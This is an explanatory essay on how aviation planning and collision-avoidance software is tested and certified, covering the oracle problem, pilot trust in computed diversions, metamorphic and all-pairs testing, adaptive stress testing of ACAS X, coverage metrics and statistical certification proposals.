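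To confirm that no better plan exists, an expert has to rule out every route the planner did not return. A person who checked one route a minute, day and night, would need about 19 years for a map with ten waypoints. On a map with three waypoints, a pilot can use the same shortcut as the planner and notice that any permitted way to B passes through R and takes at least 34 minutes. But NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, which ranks landing sites for a damaged airliner, searches a network of 1,000 points and 100,000 connections. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, by Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, reports that the search typically examines about 20,000 of those connections, which is more steps of reasoning than any pilot could follow.

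Experts also cannot reliably judge a path by its appearance. The raw paths from that network could be far from optimal, and Meuleau and colleagues thought they did not look very good on the display. They added a second search that shortens and smooths each path, which made the paths look more natural, but a smooth, natural-looking path can still lead to the wrong runway.

The claim that no plan exists is even harder for an expert to check, because there is no plan to inspect. A mistake here could also be more dangerous, because a crew that wrongly believes it has no airport within reach might attempt a landing on the 1,400-metre runway at A, or in a field. The two claims are closely related, because if no plan is faster than 30 minutes, an aircraft with slightly less than 30 minutes of fuel has no plan.

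A single counterexample is enough to refute either claim. For example, a pilot who finds a permissible 28-minute route has shown that the 30-minute route is not the best. But searching for an hour without finding a faster route doesn't prove that none exists. Inspection can therefore expose a mistake, but it cannot confirm either claim unless the planner also produces a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple program confirm the claim.

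### When experts disagree about what "best" means

In the invented example, the best plan is the one with the shortest flying time, but there is no agreed measure of the best plan for a real diversion. In *Beyond Recommendations*, a study led from the Bavarian research institute fortiss, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) start from the view that there is "no inherent right or wrong in most diversion decisions".

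In a scenario used by researchers, a passenger has a heart attack over the sea on a flight from Tenerife to Munich, and the nearest airport is Casablanca. The researchers discussed the case with four airline pilots, who said they would go to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife, whichever was faster. Staying in Europe would make it easier to continue the flight, and they assumed the passenger would get better treatment there. Later, 32 other pilots faced the same emergency in a simulator, and 31 of them chose Casablanca. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Some who had flown in the region said that many colleagues were reluctant to divert to Africa, and that the reluctance was unwarranted in this case.

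A planner that returned Casablanca would have failed a test if the four pilots had written the expected answers, but passed if the 32 had written them.

The software in this study produced a single answer by scoring each airport on each criterion and adding the scores, using weights that the researchers had tuned by hand. A program can check exactly which airport has the highest total, but a pilot who would choose other weights could still reasonably disagree that it is the best. The pilots also disagreed about what belonged in the formula. One wanted the system to consider only hard facts such as wind and fuel, while another wanted it to judge when an emergency was serious enough to justify breaking a limit.

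### What a customer can require

*Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), written at SRI International for NASA, notes that failures of AI software may go unnoticed in service because its users do not know what the correct output should be. A wrong fault diagnosis, for example, might come to light only when somebody strips down the engine. Rushby also sets out what a customer can still specify when nobody can specify the ideal output.

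Rushby proposed separating requirements that depend on expertise from those that do not. Service requirements cover matters such as input formats and processing speed, and engineers can test them as they would for any software. Competency requirements concern the quality of the answers. He divided these into desired competency, which is how good the answers should be, and minimum competency, which is how bad they are allowed to be.

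His example was a program that planned how to load army vehicles onto transport aircraft, including loads that the crew would drop by parachute. It was hard to define an optimal loading plan, and harder still to tell whether a given plan was optimal. But the aircraft had to stay in trim at every stage of unloading, and a separate program could check this by calculating the centre of gravity at each stage. A similar check seems the right place to start for a diversion planner, with the rules on fuel, runways and airspace as the minimum. However, the 38-minute route through P and R to B and the 30-minute route to C both obey all the rules, so this check cannot show which is better.

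A panel of experts usually judges desired competency, and Rushby recounts two evaluations that show how much the result depends on the way the panel works. The developers of MYCIN, a medical program, mixed its recommendations with those of nine people, from students to faculty members, and gave them all to experts who did not know which were which. The experts judged 65 percent of MYCIN's recommendations correct, which looks low on its own but is better than the result for any of the nine people, none of whom scored above 62.5 percent.

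The other program, R1, worked out how to assemble the parts of a computer order. Twelve experts reviewed its output in five rounds of ten orders, and the company then put R1 into routine use. A year later, an expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40 to 50 percent of them. Each round had used the ten most recent orders, many of them trivial. The reviewers had also disagreed about how to configure a computer. So the percentage of answers that experts approve means little unless we know how hard the cases were and how often the experts agree with one another.

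### What pilots do with a computed diversion

A pilot who receives a computed diversion in flight has the same difficulty as a tester in judging whether it is right, and less time to do so. The fortiss experiment is the most informative of the three studies here because in one scenario the researchers deliberately made the advice worse than it looked.

Zhang and colleagues divided 32 professional pilots from four German airlines into four groups of eight. All flew the same three emergencies in an Airbus A320 simulator, using a tablet that listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. The first group saw only this list. The second also received up to three recommended airports once the emergency began. The third saw coloured highlights marking possible problems at each airport, starting in normal flight, but received no recommendations. The fourth had the highlights in normal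 flight and recommendations in the emergency.

In the third scenario, a power cut closes Hamburg about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, without taking traffic into account. But every other flight to Hamburg must also divert, and in the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The four pilots consulted beforehand had raised the traffic at Hanover without prompting, so a professional could reasonably be expected to consider it.

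| Support | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| List only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the plain list was statistically significant (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test), and with eight pilots in a group, its size is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.9 to 39. Hanover was also one of the airline's three preferred airports, which the researchers told any pilot who asked. Still, the pilots' reasoning is consistent with the result. Only two pilots in the recommendation group thought of the traffic, and both were among the three who ignored the recommendations and thought the problem through themselves.

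The researchers had told all the pilots that the system considered only what the table showed. The recommendation group therefore had the information they needed to doubt the system's poor advice, but most of them accepted it. They checked the plan against the facts on the screen, and Hanover was a good choice based on those facts.

The highlights led some pilots away from a good option. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots with the plain list dismissed the wet runways in a few words or did not mention them. Many of those who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, even though they did not consider the braking conditions critical, and one said the colour had drawn him towards Hanover. The study was less suited to testing whether pilots wrongly reject good advice. In the engine-failure scenario, the researchers meant the recommendation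 to be sound, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose the recommended airport, including nearly all of those who saw no recommendation.

Checking also takes time. In the medical emergency, pilots with recommendations alone were about as fast as pilots with the plain list, because they stopped to verify the advice. Those who had first used the highlights in normal flight took 82 seconds less on average than the recommendation-only group, although the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.07). Many of them had already chosen Casablanca in case of an urgent problem, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

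NASA's evaluation of the Emergency Landing Planner was more realistic but provides less evidence about errors. Meuleau and colleagues put five teams of airline pilots in a full-motion simulator for two days each. Each team flew 16 runs, which combined damage to the aircraft, mild or severe weather, and one of three aids: a list of nearby airports, a list ranked by risk, or the full planner with routes. In mild weather, the planner made no measurable improvement because a large airport nearby was usually the best choice and the pilots found it without help. In bad weather, pilots generally decided faster with the planner. In a few very difficult cases, they took more than 20 minutes with the simple list, compared with four or five minutes with the planner.

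The computed routes did not measurably improve the quality of the decisions, although pilots liked having them. The researchers describe many of their results as anecdotal, because the samples were small and the crews grew familiar with the scenarios. An answer can be right when the planner produces it and wrong soon after. In one run, the aircraft had a damaged left wing, and the planner's first route began with a right turn. By the time the crew had decided, a right turn was no longer practical because of how the damaged aircraft handled.

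NASA tested explanations as a possible remedy, using a later tool that has the same planning algorithm but advises an operator on the ground. In the experiment, which Sadler, Battiste and colleagues report in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, 12 airline pilots played the operator. Each pilot worked through six scenarios and had to find diversions for six aircraft in each. The tool gave either a recommendation alone, a recommendation with its chance of success (for example, a 55 percent chance of completing the approach and landing), or a recommendation with its chance of success and the reasons behind that estimate.

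When the pilots had more explanation, they trusted the tool more and accepted its advice more often. They were more likely to look up the weather reports and approach charts behind a recommendation, or to ask about other airports, when they had little explanation and when the risk was high.

Sadler and colleagues take this as confirmation that transparency helps people rely on automation, but the experiment supports only part of that claim. Every recommendation was the best option according to the tool's own risk estimate, so by that measure, explanations made pilots less likely to reject good advice. Because no pilot received bad advice, the experiment could not have detected whether explanations also make people accept bad advice more readily. The drop in checking is a reason to worry that they do. Zhang and colleagues cite research in other fields in which explanations led even experts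 to trust a system blindly.

In the fortiss study, 17 of the 32 pilots asked what exactly the figures covered, for instance whether the fuel at the destination included the final reserve. Only a few asked how the system weighted its criteria or reached a recommendation. Knowing what the figures cover would at least help a pilot notice what the system leaves out.

In the press release *Flying safely with AI* (2024), the institute fortiss recommends defining the software's task so that pilots stay fully involved in the decision, recognise errors and use their knowledge of the context to compensate for them. The Hanover results support keeping pilots involved, but also suggest that a designer should not count on a pilot to catch an error once a finished answer is on the screen.

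### Comparing the answer with a second solver

A tester can replace the expert with another program that solves the same problem. Suppose two teams write diversion planners independently, and a test uses the case from the previous section in which the arrival procedure at C adds five minutes. The first planner has the faulty stopping rule and returns C at 35 minutes, while the second returns B at 34. If both routes obey the rules, the tester can tell that the first planner's answer is not the best without knowing the correct answer in advance. The tester should compare flying times rather than routes, because two different routes can be equally fast.

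When the two planners agree, the evidence is much weaker. Both may have the same fault, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Two planners that ignore traffic would both choose Hanover. They may also rely on the same wrong information. If the shared database wrongly gives the runway at B as 1,400 metres, both planners reject B and agree on C.

Making the second solver as simple as possible reduces the risk that both solvers share a programming mistake. On a map with ten waypoints, a program can try all 3.6 million orders in about four seconds, at a million orders a second. The program is short enough for an engineer to read line by line. But it works only on small maps, so it cannot reveal faults that appear only on large ones, such as a list of partial routes that exceeds the available memory.

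A rough comparison can still save an expert's time. Rushby suggested running an expert system alongside a simple formula that adds up a few weighted factors. The tester accepts cases where the two agree, perhaps after checking a sample, and sends the rest to an expert. He cited evidence that such formulas can be surprisingly good. In one study of students' future grades, the experts' predictions had a validity of 0.37, while a formula that weighted every factor equally reached 0.60.

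That success depends on each factor always pushing the answer in the same direction, which is not true of a planner whose choice can jump when one airport closes. For diversions, a better rough rule might be "the nearest large airport with a long runway". The NASA simulator runs suggest that this rule would usually agree with a good planner in mild weather, so the expert could concentrate on diversions in storms. The tester would have to accept that the rule and the planner will sometimes agree on a wrong answer.

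### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test runs the same program twice. Between runs, the tester changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, then checks whether the two outputs are consistent with that effect. For example, if a planner is meant to find the fastest route, closing an airport must never make its route faster, because the closure removes some routes and adds none.

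The faulty planner fails this test. With the slow arrival at C, it stops at the first complete route and returns C at 35 minutes. The tester then closes C and runs the planner again. Now the first complete route leads through R to B, and the planner returns 34 minutes. Closing an airport cannot make the fastest route faster, so the tester knows, without a second planner or an expert, that at least one of the answers is wrong.

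Whether the test finds the fault depends on the situation and the change. If the tester had closed A or B instead, the faulty planner would have returned C at 35 minutes both times and passed. The test would also miss the fault in the original situation, without the slow arrival, because the planner correctly returns C at 30 minutes and, after C closes, B at 34. A metamorphic test finds a fault only if the fault affects the two runs differently, so testers need many situations and several kinds of change. For example, adding fuel must never make the best plan slower, and renaming the airports must not change the flying time. If the planner finds a route with 32 minutes of fuel, it must also find one with 40, so the tester can partly check a claim that no plan exists.

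A similar idea works for a learned policy, a neural network that chooses one action after another, with no claim that the resulting plan is the best. When such a policy crashes in a simulation, it is often unclear whether any policy could have avoided the crash. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022), by Eniser, Gros and colleagues, compares pairs of situations in which one is clearly easier than the other, for instance with fewer obstacles. If the policy survives the harder situation but fails in the easier one, the failure was avoidable. The test found avoidable failures in neural networks in three simulated games. It detects a failure only if the tester can construct a harder situation that the policy survives, and results from games do not show how many faults it would find in aircraft software.

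Some planners break these relations without a programming mistake. A planner that must answer within six seconds may run out of time on the larger problem and do better after a closure makes it smaller. The Emergency Landing Planner builds its network from sampled points, and a different sample can give a slightly faster path. The tester can use the same points for both runs or allow a small tolerance, but a tolerance of two minutes would hide the one-minute error above.

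Mistakes that affect both runs in the same way pass every test of this kind. A planner that always returns "no route" passes because it never returns a faster route when an airport closes. One that reads a west wind as an east wind can also pass, because its routes are consistent with one another for the reversed wind. A planner that does not account for traffic can pass too. If the tester closes Hamburg, the planner recommends Hanover, and the test detects no error because the flight takes no less time than before.

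## What sampled tests and simulation show

When testers cannot run every case, the value of a pass depends on which cases they chose. The best-documented example for a planner that flew is the Remote Agent, a program that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 space probe over four days in May 1999. *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth* (Muscettola, 2000) describes its planner as the first automatic one to operate in interplanetary space.

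### Testing the Remote Agent planner

The Remote Agent planner received goals, such as firing the ion engine or photographing asteroids to work out the probe's position, and used backtracking search to turn them into a timetable without conflicts. Nobody would review a plan before the spacecraft carried it out, so the team had to find the planner's faults beforehand. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how they did this. The planner could fail by returning an incorrect plan or by finding no plan within its time limit, which the testers called a failure to converge.

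The testers described the planner's input with 20 parameters, including the start time of the plan, the state of the camera and the time needed for a turn. When a parameter had many possible values, they tested only a few of them. An engineer picked these by intuition about where the planner's behaviour might change, or took a high, a middle and a low value. Even the chosen values have about 30 billion combinations, although some could not occur in operation.

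The team reduced the number with all-pairs testing, in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of each other parameter. For the diversion planner in the earlier example, three parameters with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Wind from | Airspace block | Fuel (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | Open | 28 |
| 2 | West | Closed | 40 |
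| 3 | East | Open | 40 |
| 4 | East | Closed | 28 |

The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters, and a few hundred tests can cover every pair of values for 80 parameters. But the four tests above leave out the combination of a west wind, a closed block and 28 minutes of fuel, which is the one case in the earlier example where the planner finds no route. They would miss a fault that appears only when all three values occur together.

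For the Remote Agent, the method produced 126 cases. When a case failed, the cause was hard to find because the input differed from a normal one in many ways. The testers added 119 "all-values" cases, each of which changed a single parameter in an input known to work. Another 22 cases tested the interfaces. These add up to 267, but Smith and colleagues give the total as 289.

Two automatic oracles judged the results. One checked whether the planner had produced a plan in time. The other checked the plan against requirements written in formal logic, which spacecraft engineers had reviewed in an English version. The testers recorded 193 faults:

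| Kind of fault | Found by all-values cases | Added by all-pairs cases | Found by other tests or by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

The two systematic sets found 88 percent of the known faults in the first two rows, but only half of those in the interfaces and the engine. Changing one value at a time revealed 104 faults, and testing pairs of values added only 25. Smith and colleagues suggest that testing triples would add fewer still. That is plausible, but the table cannot confirm it, because it counts only faults that somebody found and would usually omit a fault that needs three particular values. The team knew of one such fault, which depended on the time to start the engine, the time until the next photographs and the duration of a turn.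 All-pairs testing missed it, and engineers found it by luck while integrating the software.

Running the cases took only 0.1 of the 5.6 work-weeks in a full test cycle. More than half of the total went on updating the cases and tools, because the planner's inputs kept changing. Diagnosis was also slow, especially when the planner had found no plan, because the analyst then had only a record of the search to work from and no incorrect plan to show which activity was wrong.

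The testers concentrated on variations of the two sets of goals they expected to use, which kept the number of cases manageable. Shortly before the experiment, the project shortened the main set from six days to two and dropped five goals. Smith and colleagues write in one place that the change exposed no new bugs, and in another that the tighter schedule caused new convergence failures. Either way, the testers had not designed the earlier tests for the revised goals.

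The team then studied the final goals and worked out 25 start times at which the plan's structure should change. They ran 88 cases at, near and between these times, found two more bugs, and concluded that the planner would fail to find a plan at only 0.5 percent of possible start times. Testing on both sides of a switching point in this way is hard to arrange for a diversion planner. It was feasible here because the goals no longer changed and the testers could concentrate on the start time.

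The planner showed no faults in flight, but this is weak evidence of its reliability because it can have made only a handful of plans in four days. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of its reliability. For later missions, in which the planner would have to be trusted with any set of goals, they estimated that only 175 test cases would cover every pair of values across 140 parameters with three values each. They could not tell whether those cases would be enough, because nobody had a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a planning model.

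### Simulating encounters for ACAS X

The most important failure of a collision avoidance system is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A program can detect this, so testers can simulate millions of encounters and count the near mid-air collisions without having an expert judge each advisory.

The simulated encounters need to resemble real ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a statistical encounter model from Lincoln Laboratory, learned from a large body of radar data covering all US airspace. The simulator uses the model to draw the starting positions, speeds and headings of two aircraft, and how each pilot would turn, climb or change speed if no advisory came. It then advances both aircraft second by second. Simulated sensors feed the collision avoidance software,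 the software issues advisories, and simulated pilots respond.

The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Suppose 1,000 encounters produce 100 near collisions when neither aircraft has a system. With the system, eight of those 100 still happen, and the advisories cause two new ones in encounters that would have been harmless. The risk ratio is 10/100, or 0.1. Running the same encounters with and without the system also separates the near collisions it did not prevent from those it caused.

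A system could achieve a low risk ratio by telling aircraft to move apart at the slightest doubt, but pilots would soon stop trusting it, so testers also measure the alert rate. Lee and colleagues quote results for both measures from FAA material, based on studies at Lincoln Laboratory. These results compare a development version of ACAS Xa with the older system, TCAS, rather than with unequipped aircraft, so they show the improvement over TCAS and not a risk ratio in the strict sense.

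| Measure | Simulated encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions per encounter, Lincoln Laboratory model | 5,956,128 | 2.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
| Near collisions per encounter, second set | 75,173,906 | 4.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ | 17% |
| Near collisions per encounter, third set | 100,000 | 4.11 × 10⁻² | 1.87 × 10⁻² | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
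| Alerts to aircraft in level flight 500 feet apart vertically | 175,184 | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
| Advisories that reversed direction | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

ACAS Xa reduced both near collisions and alerts, a much stronger result than reducing either alone. The result is unlikely to be due to chance. If every encounter in the first row counted equally, there were about 1,300 near collisions with TCAS and about 1,040 with ACAS Xa.

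The choice of encounters matters far more than the number of runs. The probability of a near collision with TCAS is almost 200 times higher in the third set than in the first, and the improvement ranges from 17 to 54 percent. To get a failure rate per flight hour, an engineer would have to multiply the near-collision probability by how often aircraft get into such encounters, which is a separate estimate with its own errors.

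Simulation results also depend on how the pilots are modelled. In the simulator Lee and colleagues built for their tests, every pilot complies perfectly, starting five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after any later one. The sensors have no noise, and both aircraft carry the same system. Perfect compliance is an optimistic assumption, because real pilots do not always comply, as the Überlingen collision showed. The simulator is pessimistic in another respect, because it leaves out the warnings of nearby traffic that real systems give pilots before the first advisory. These warnings should prevent some sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft.

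### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random simulation estimates how often a system fails, but it is an inefficient way to find out how it fails, because most runs end safely and the few failures may depend on very unlikely events. Lee and colleagues, some of whom worked on validating ACAS X, developed adaptive stress testing to find these failures. A learning algorithm controls the chance events in a simulation and searches for the most probable sequence that ends in failure.

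In the collision avoidance tests, the chance events were the pilots' own manoeuvres. The search for one encounter works as follows:

1. The simulator places the aircraft in a fixed starting situation.
2. At each second, the algorithm chooses a seed, a number that determines what the simulator's random number generator will produce. The seed therefore fixes how the pilots manoeuvre in that second.
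3. The algorithm receives a reward equal to the logarithm of that manoeuvre's probability. Unlikely manoeuvres have large negative logarithms, so they cost more.
4. If the run ends in a near collision, the algorithm receives a fixed bonus. If it ends safely, the algorithm receives a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft, so a near miss scores better than a wide one.
5. The algorithm starts again from the same situation. It returns more often to seeds that led to high rewards, but keeps trying others it has neglected. After a few thousand runs, it reports the sequence with the highest total reward.

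The logarithms make the sum of the rewards equivalent to a product of probabilities. With x₀, x₁ and so on for the successive chance events and s₀, s₁ and so on for the situations in which they occur, the algorithm looks for the sequence that maximises

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

among those that end in failure. Suppose one path to a near collision needs three manoeuvres with probability 0.1 each, and another needs two with probability 0.5 and one with probability 0.01. The products are 0.001 and 0.0025, so the algorithm prefers the second path, although it contains the least likely single manoeuvre.

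*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator combines sensor, aircraft and pilot models and is too complicated to control every part explicitly. The FAA had also supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that did not reveal its internal state. Choosing seeds lets the algorithm work without the source code or the internal state, and an engineer can replay any failure exactly by entering the same seeds again.

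Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18. The encounters began in situations likely to lead to a near collision, and the search algorithm steered the pilots towards one, so the count does not estimate how often ACAS X fails. The search is useful because it identified causes of failure. In several encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot reacted, so a climb advisory that was correct when issued sent one aircraft up towards the other. Other failures required very fast turns, or a pilot who first manoeuvred against the advisory and then obeyed it. Most of the failures combined several such causes, and Lee and colleagues judged them extremely rare in operation.

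With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. ACAS X systems coordinate in pairs, so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they pass above and below. In one notable pattern of near collisions, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and followed the same vertical rate, so none gained any separation. Testing each pair separately would not have revealed this problem, which the ACAS X developers already knew about and were working on.

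A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and searches for encounters in which only one of them fails. From 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. Some of the 28 resulted from a deliberate trade-off. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS. This avoids many unnecessary alerts but occasionally leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. The overall averages in the table above do not show this weakness.

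Given the same computing time as adaptive stress testing, random simulation of the 100 two-aircraft encounters found no near collisions. But when adaptive stress testing finds no failure, the tester cannot tell whether the encounter is safe or the search was too short. The failures it does find cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because the search reports only the most likely path to failure it has found and does not count the others.

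Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, applied the method to a developmental commercial flight management system. They tested the part that predicts the aircraft's trajectory from waypoints and the conditions along the route. Their version of the method, which scores each case only at the end of the simulation, found more failures, and more probable ones, than the baseline methods did. Hochwarth, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software*, concluded that the method appears to fit within DO-178C and Overarching Properties, an alternative approach to certification based on a few broad properties. They argue that it can expose faulty interactions between components that each pass their own requirements-based tests.

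The oracle problem would arise again if adaptive stress testing were used on a diversion planner, because the algorithm needs a program that recognises failure and preferably measures how close a run came to it. A route through closed airspace is easy to recognise, and the fuel left on landing could serve as the distance from failure. But a legal route that takes eight minutes longer than necessary would count as a success unless the tester had a second solver to compare it with.

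### Covering the operational design domain

Stress testing concentrates on the worst cases, but regulators also want to know whether the tests missed parts of the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the function is meant to work. Under EASA's machine learning guidance, test data should cover the whole ODD and be representative of it, but the guidance does not specify how to measure coverage or representativeness. Two 2026 studies from the German Aerospace Center propose measures and try them on old simulation data for HCAS and VCAS, the open-source stand-ins for ACAS X.

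Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) address completeness in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* by dividing each input of VCAS into intervals, or bins. Relative altitude gets 100 bins, time to closest approach 60, the vertical rates of the two aircraft 32 each, and the previous advisory 9. This gives 55,296,000 combinations, each of which counts as covered if at least one row of test data falls into it.

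They then reduce the number in three steps. First, they leave out the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical rate, which was fixed at zero in their simulations, leaving 192,000 combinations. Second, they remove altitudes from which no conflict could develop in time. An aircraft climbing or descending at the maximum 3,200 feet per minute covers about 53 feet per second, so with τ seconds left, a near collision is possible only if the intruder is within 100 + 53τ feet vertically. Third, they remove situations in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416 combinations.

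The 1.97 million rows of data covered 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62 percent. The low figure is not surprising, because the simulations had not been designed for coverage, but it shows that a dataset can have many rows and still cover few combinations. The method also lists the missing combinations, which a tester can use to build new scenarios.

Stefani and colleagues call the reduction conservative and say it discards no safety-relevant combination. That is true only if the system behaves sensibly in the situations they removed. If an aircraft is 300 feet below an intruder and descending, the two are moving apart, but a faulty network could advise a climb and create a conflict. Leaving out the previous advisory is also questionable, because the system uses it to choose the next one, and a fault might appear only after a particular advisory.

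Pairwise coverage, which EASA's guidance also anticipates, requires far fewer tests. The same five variables and bins give 19,280 pairs of bins to cover instead of 55 million combinations. Covering them takes at least 6,000 test cases, because each of the 100 altitudes has to occur with each of the 60 times. But collision avoidance depends on how altitude, vertical rates and time combine, so a pairwise set can miss dangerous combinations, just as the four diversion tests missed the case with no route.

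Even full coverage of all combinations would show only that the tests included each one. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient. One row of data is enough to cover a combination, even if the network gives a wrong advisory for that row or would give one a few feet higher.

### Comparing test data with expected conditions

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, address the other requirement, that test data should be representative. For each variable, the developer states a target distribution, meaning how often each range of values should occur, and compares it with the data. A common way to do this is the chi-squared test. If n is the number of rows, pᵢ the expected share of bin i and qᵢ the observed share, the test calculates

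χ² = n × Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

and rejects the match if the result is too large for chance to explain.

The factor n makes the test unsuitable for large data sets. Suppose a variable should fall into each of two bins half the time, and 50.1 percent of the rows fall into the first. With 1,000 rows, χ² is 0.004, far below the 3.84 needed to reject the match at the usual 5 percent level. With the same shares and 1.97 million rows, χ² is 7.9, and the test rejects the match because of a difference that is real but too small to matter. In the study, the test rejected even the time to closest approach in VCAS, whose distribution was almost perfectly flat, as intended. The test also assumes independent samples, but the rows are successive moments from the same simulated flights.

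Stefani and colleagues therefore chose two measures of the size of the mismatch. The first is Cramér's V, which they define here as √(χ²/n) to remove the effect of the number of rows. In the two-bin example it is 0.002 for both data sets. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly where the target expects data and there are few. An empty bin would make it infinite, so they give each empty bin a share of one in a million. They suggest that a "fail" should be 0.4 or more for V and 0.5 or more for the divergence, but these limits have no regulatory force. With 100 equally likely bins, seven empty ones are enough to fail on the divergence.

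| Variable | Target | Bins with data | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: relative altitude | Normal | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| VCAS: own vertical rate | Normal | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| HCAS: distance to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
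| HCAS: direction of intruder | Uniform | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| HCAS: relative heading | Uniform | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

A developer needs more than a count of filled bins, as the first row shows. The data filled 90 percent of the altitude bins, but most samples were within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the target distribution spread them over 2,800 feet above and below it.

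However, the reported values of V look too small. By the formula above, a V of 0.0013 with 1.97 million rows means that χ² is about 3, far too low for a rejection with 100 bins, yet Stefani and colleagues report one. In their discussion, they describe V as also normalised by the degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of bins), which would make a value for 100 bins about ten times smaller. Without this extra normalisation, V for the relative altitude would be about 1.7 instead of 0.17 and the variable would fail on both measures, so much of the apparent disagreement between the measures may come from the scaling.

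The targets are a bigger uncertainty because they came from expert judgement. Stefani and colleagues concede that some of the failures partly reflect a target that was too broad, since real encounters cluster at small differences in altitude. They suggest replacing the assumed targets with distributions taken from surveillance data, which is how Lincoln Laboratory built its encounter model. Even then, each comparison would cover only one variable, so altitudes and vertical rates could each match their targets perfectly while the dangerous combinations of the two never occurred in the data.

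### A proposal to certify by statistical sampling

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using sampling to certify AI systems. They argue that AI laws require developers to show that risk is acceptable but set no numerical limit and no method for measuring the risk, whereas aviation has its limit of 10⁻⁹. Under their proposal, a public authority would set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. The developer would then have to show by sampling that the system stays below that limit.

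The proposal usefully separates the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical question of whether a system meets the limit. The tests do not require access to the network's internals, so an outside body could repeat them, including after every update. The certificate also contains a claim that a later test could refute, unlike a file of documents about the development process.

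Levy and Perl use an existing method called RoMA. It makes many small random changes to a correctly classified input and records the highest score any wrong answer gets each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error. On ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons, where an exact count was still possible, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of the true values and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact count.

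An error of 1 percent is small for ordinary purposes, but it is ten million times a limit of 10⁻⁹ if Levy and Perl mean one percentage point. They appear to, because in another example they describe the difference between 94.44 and 94.61 percent as 0.17 percent. The normal curve is also least reliable in the far tail, where the method would need it most. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand samples can confirm the curve's shape near the middle but contain nothing that far out. Levy and Perl warn that sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures and so lead to an unsafe system being certified.

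The margin of error causes a separate difficulty. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which an average of n independent results between 0 and 1 understates the true value by more than t with a probability of at most e^(−2nt²). For 99 percent confidence, the tester therefore needs

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

inputs. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can calculate n in advance for a limit of 10⁻⁹, but they do not give the result. Since the margin t can be no larger than the limit itself, n is at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million inputs a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The failure-free formula needs only 4.6 billion tests for the same limit and confidence, because it makes use of the fact that no test failed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is conservative, and a better bound would help, but it could not get below the billions.

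The case study concerns emergency braking in cars. It describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate, so it does not show whether the approach works in practice. It adopts a limit per operating hour, while RoMA estimates a probability per altered input, so a developer would need to know how many such inputs arrive in an hour to compare the two.

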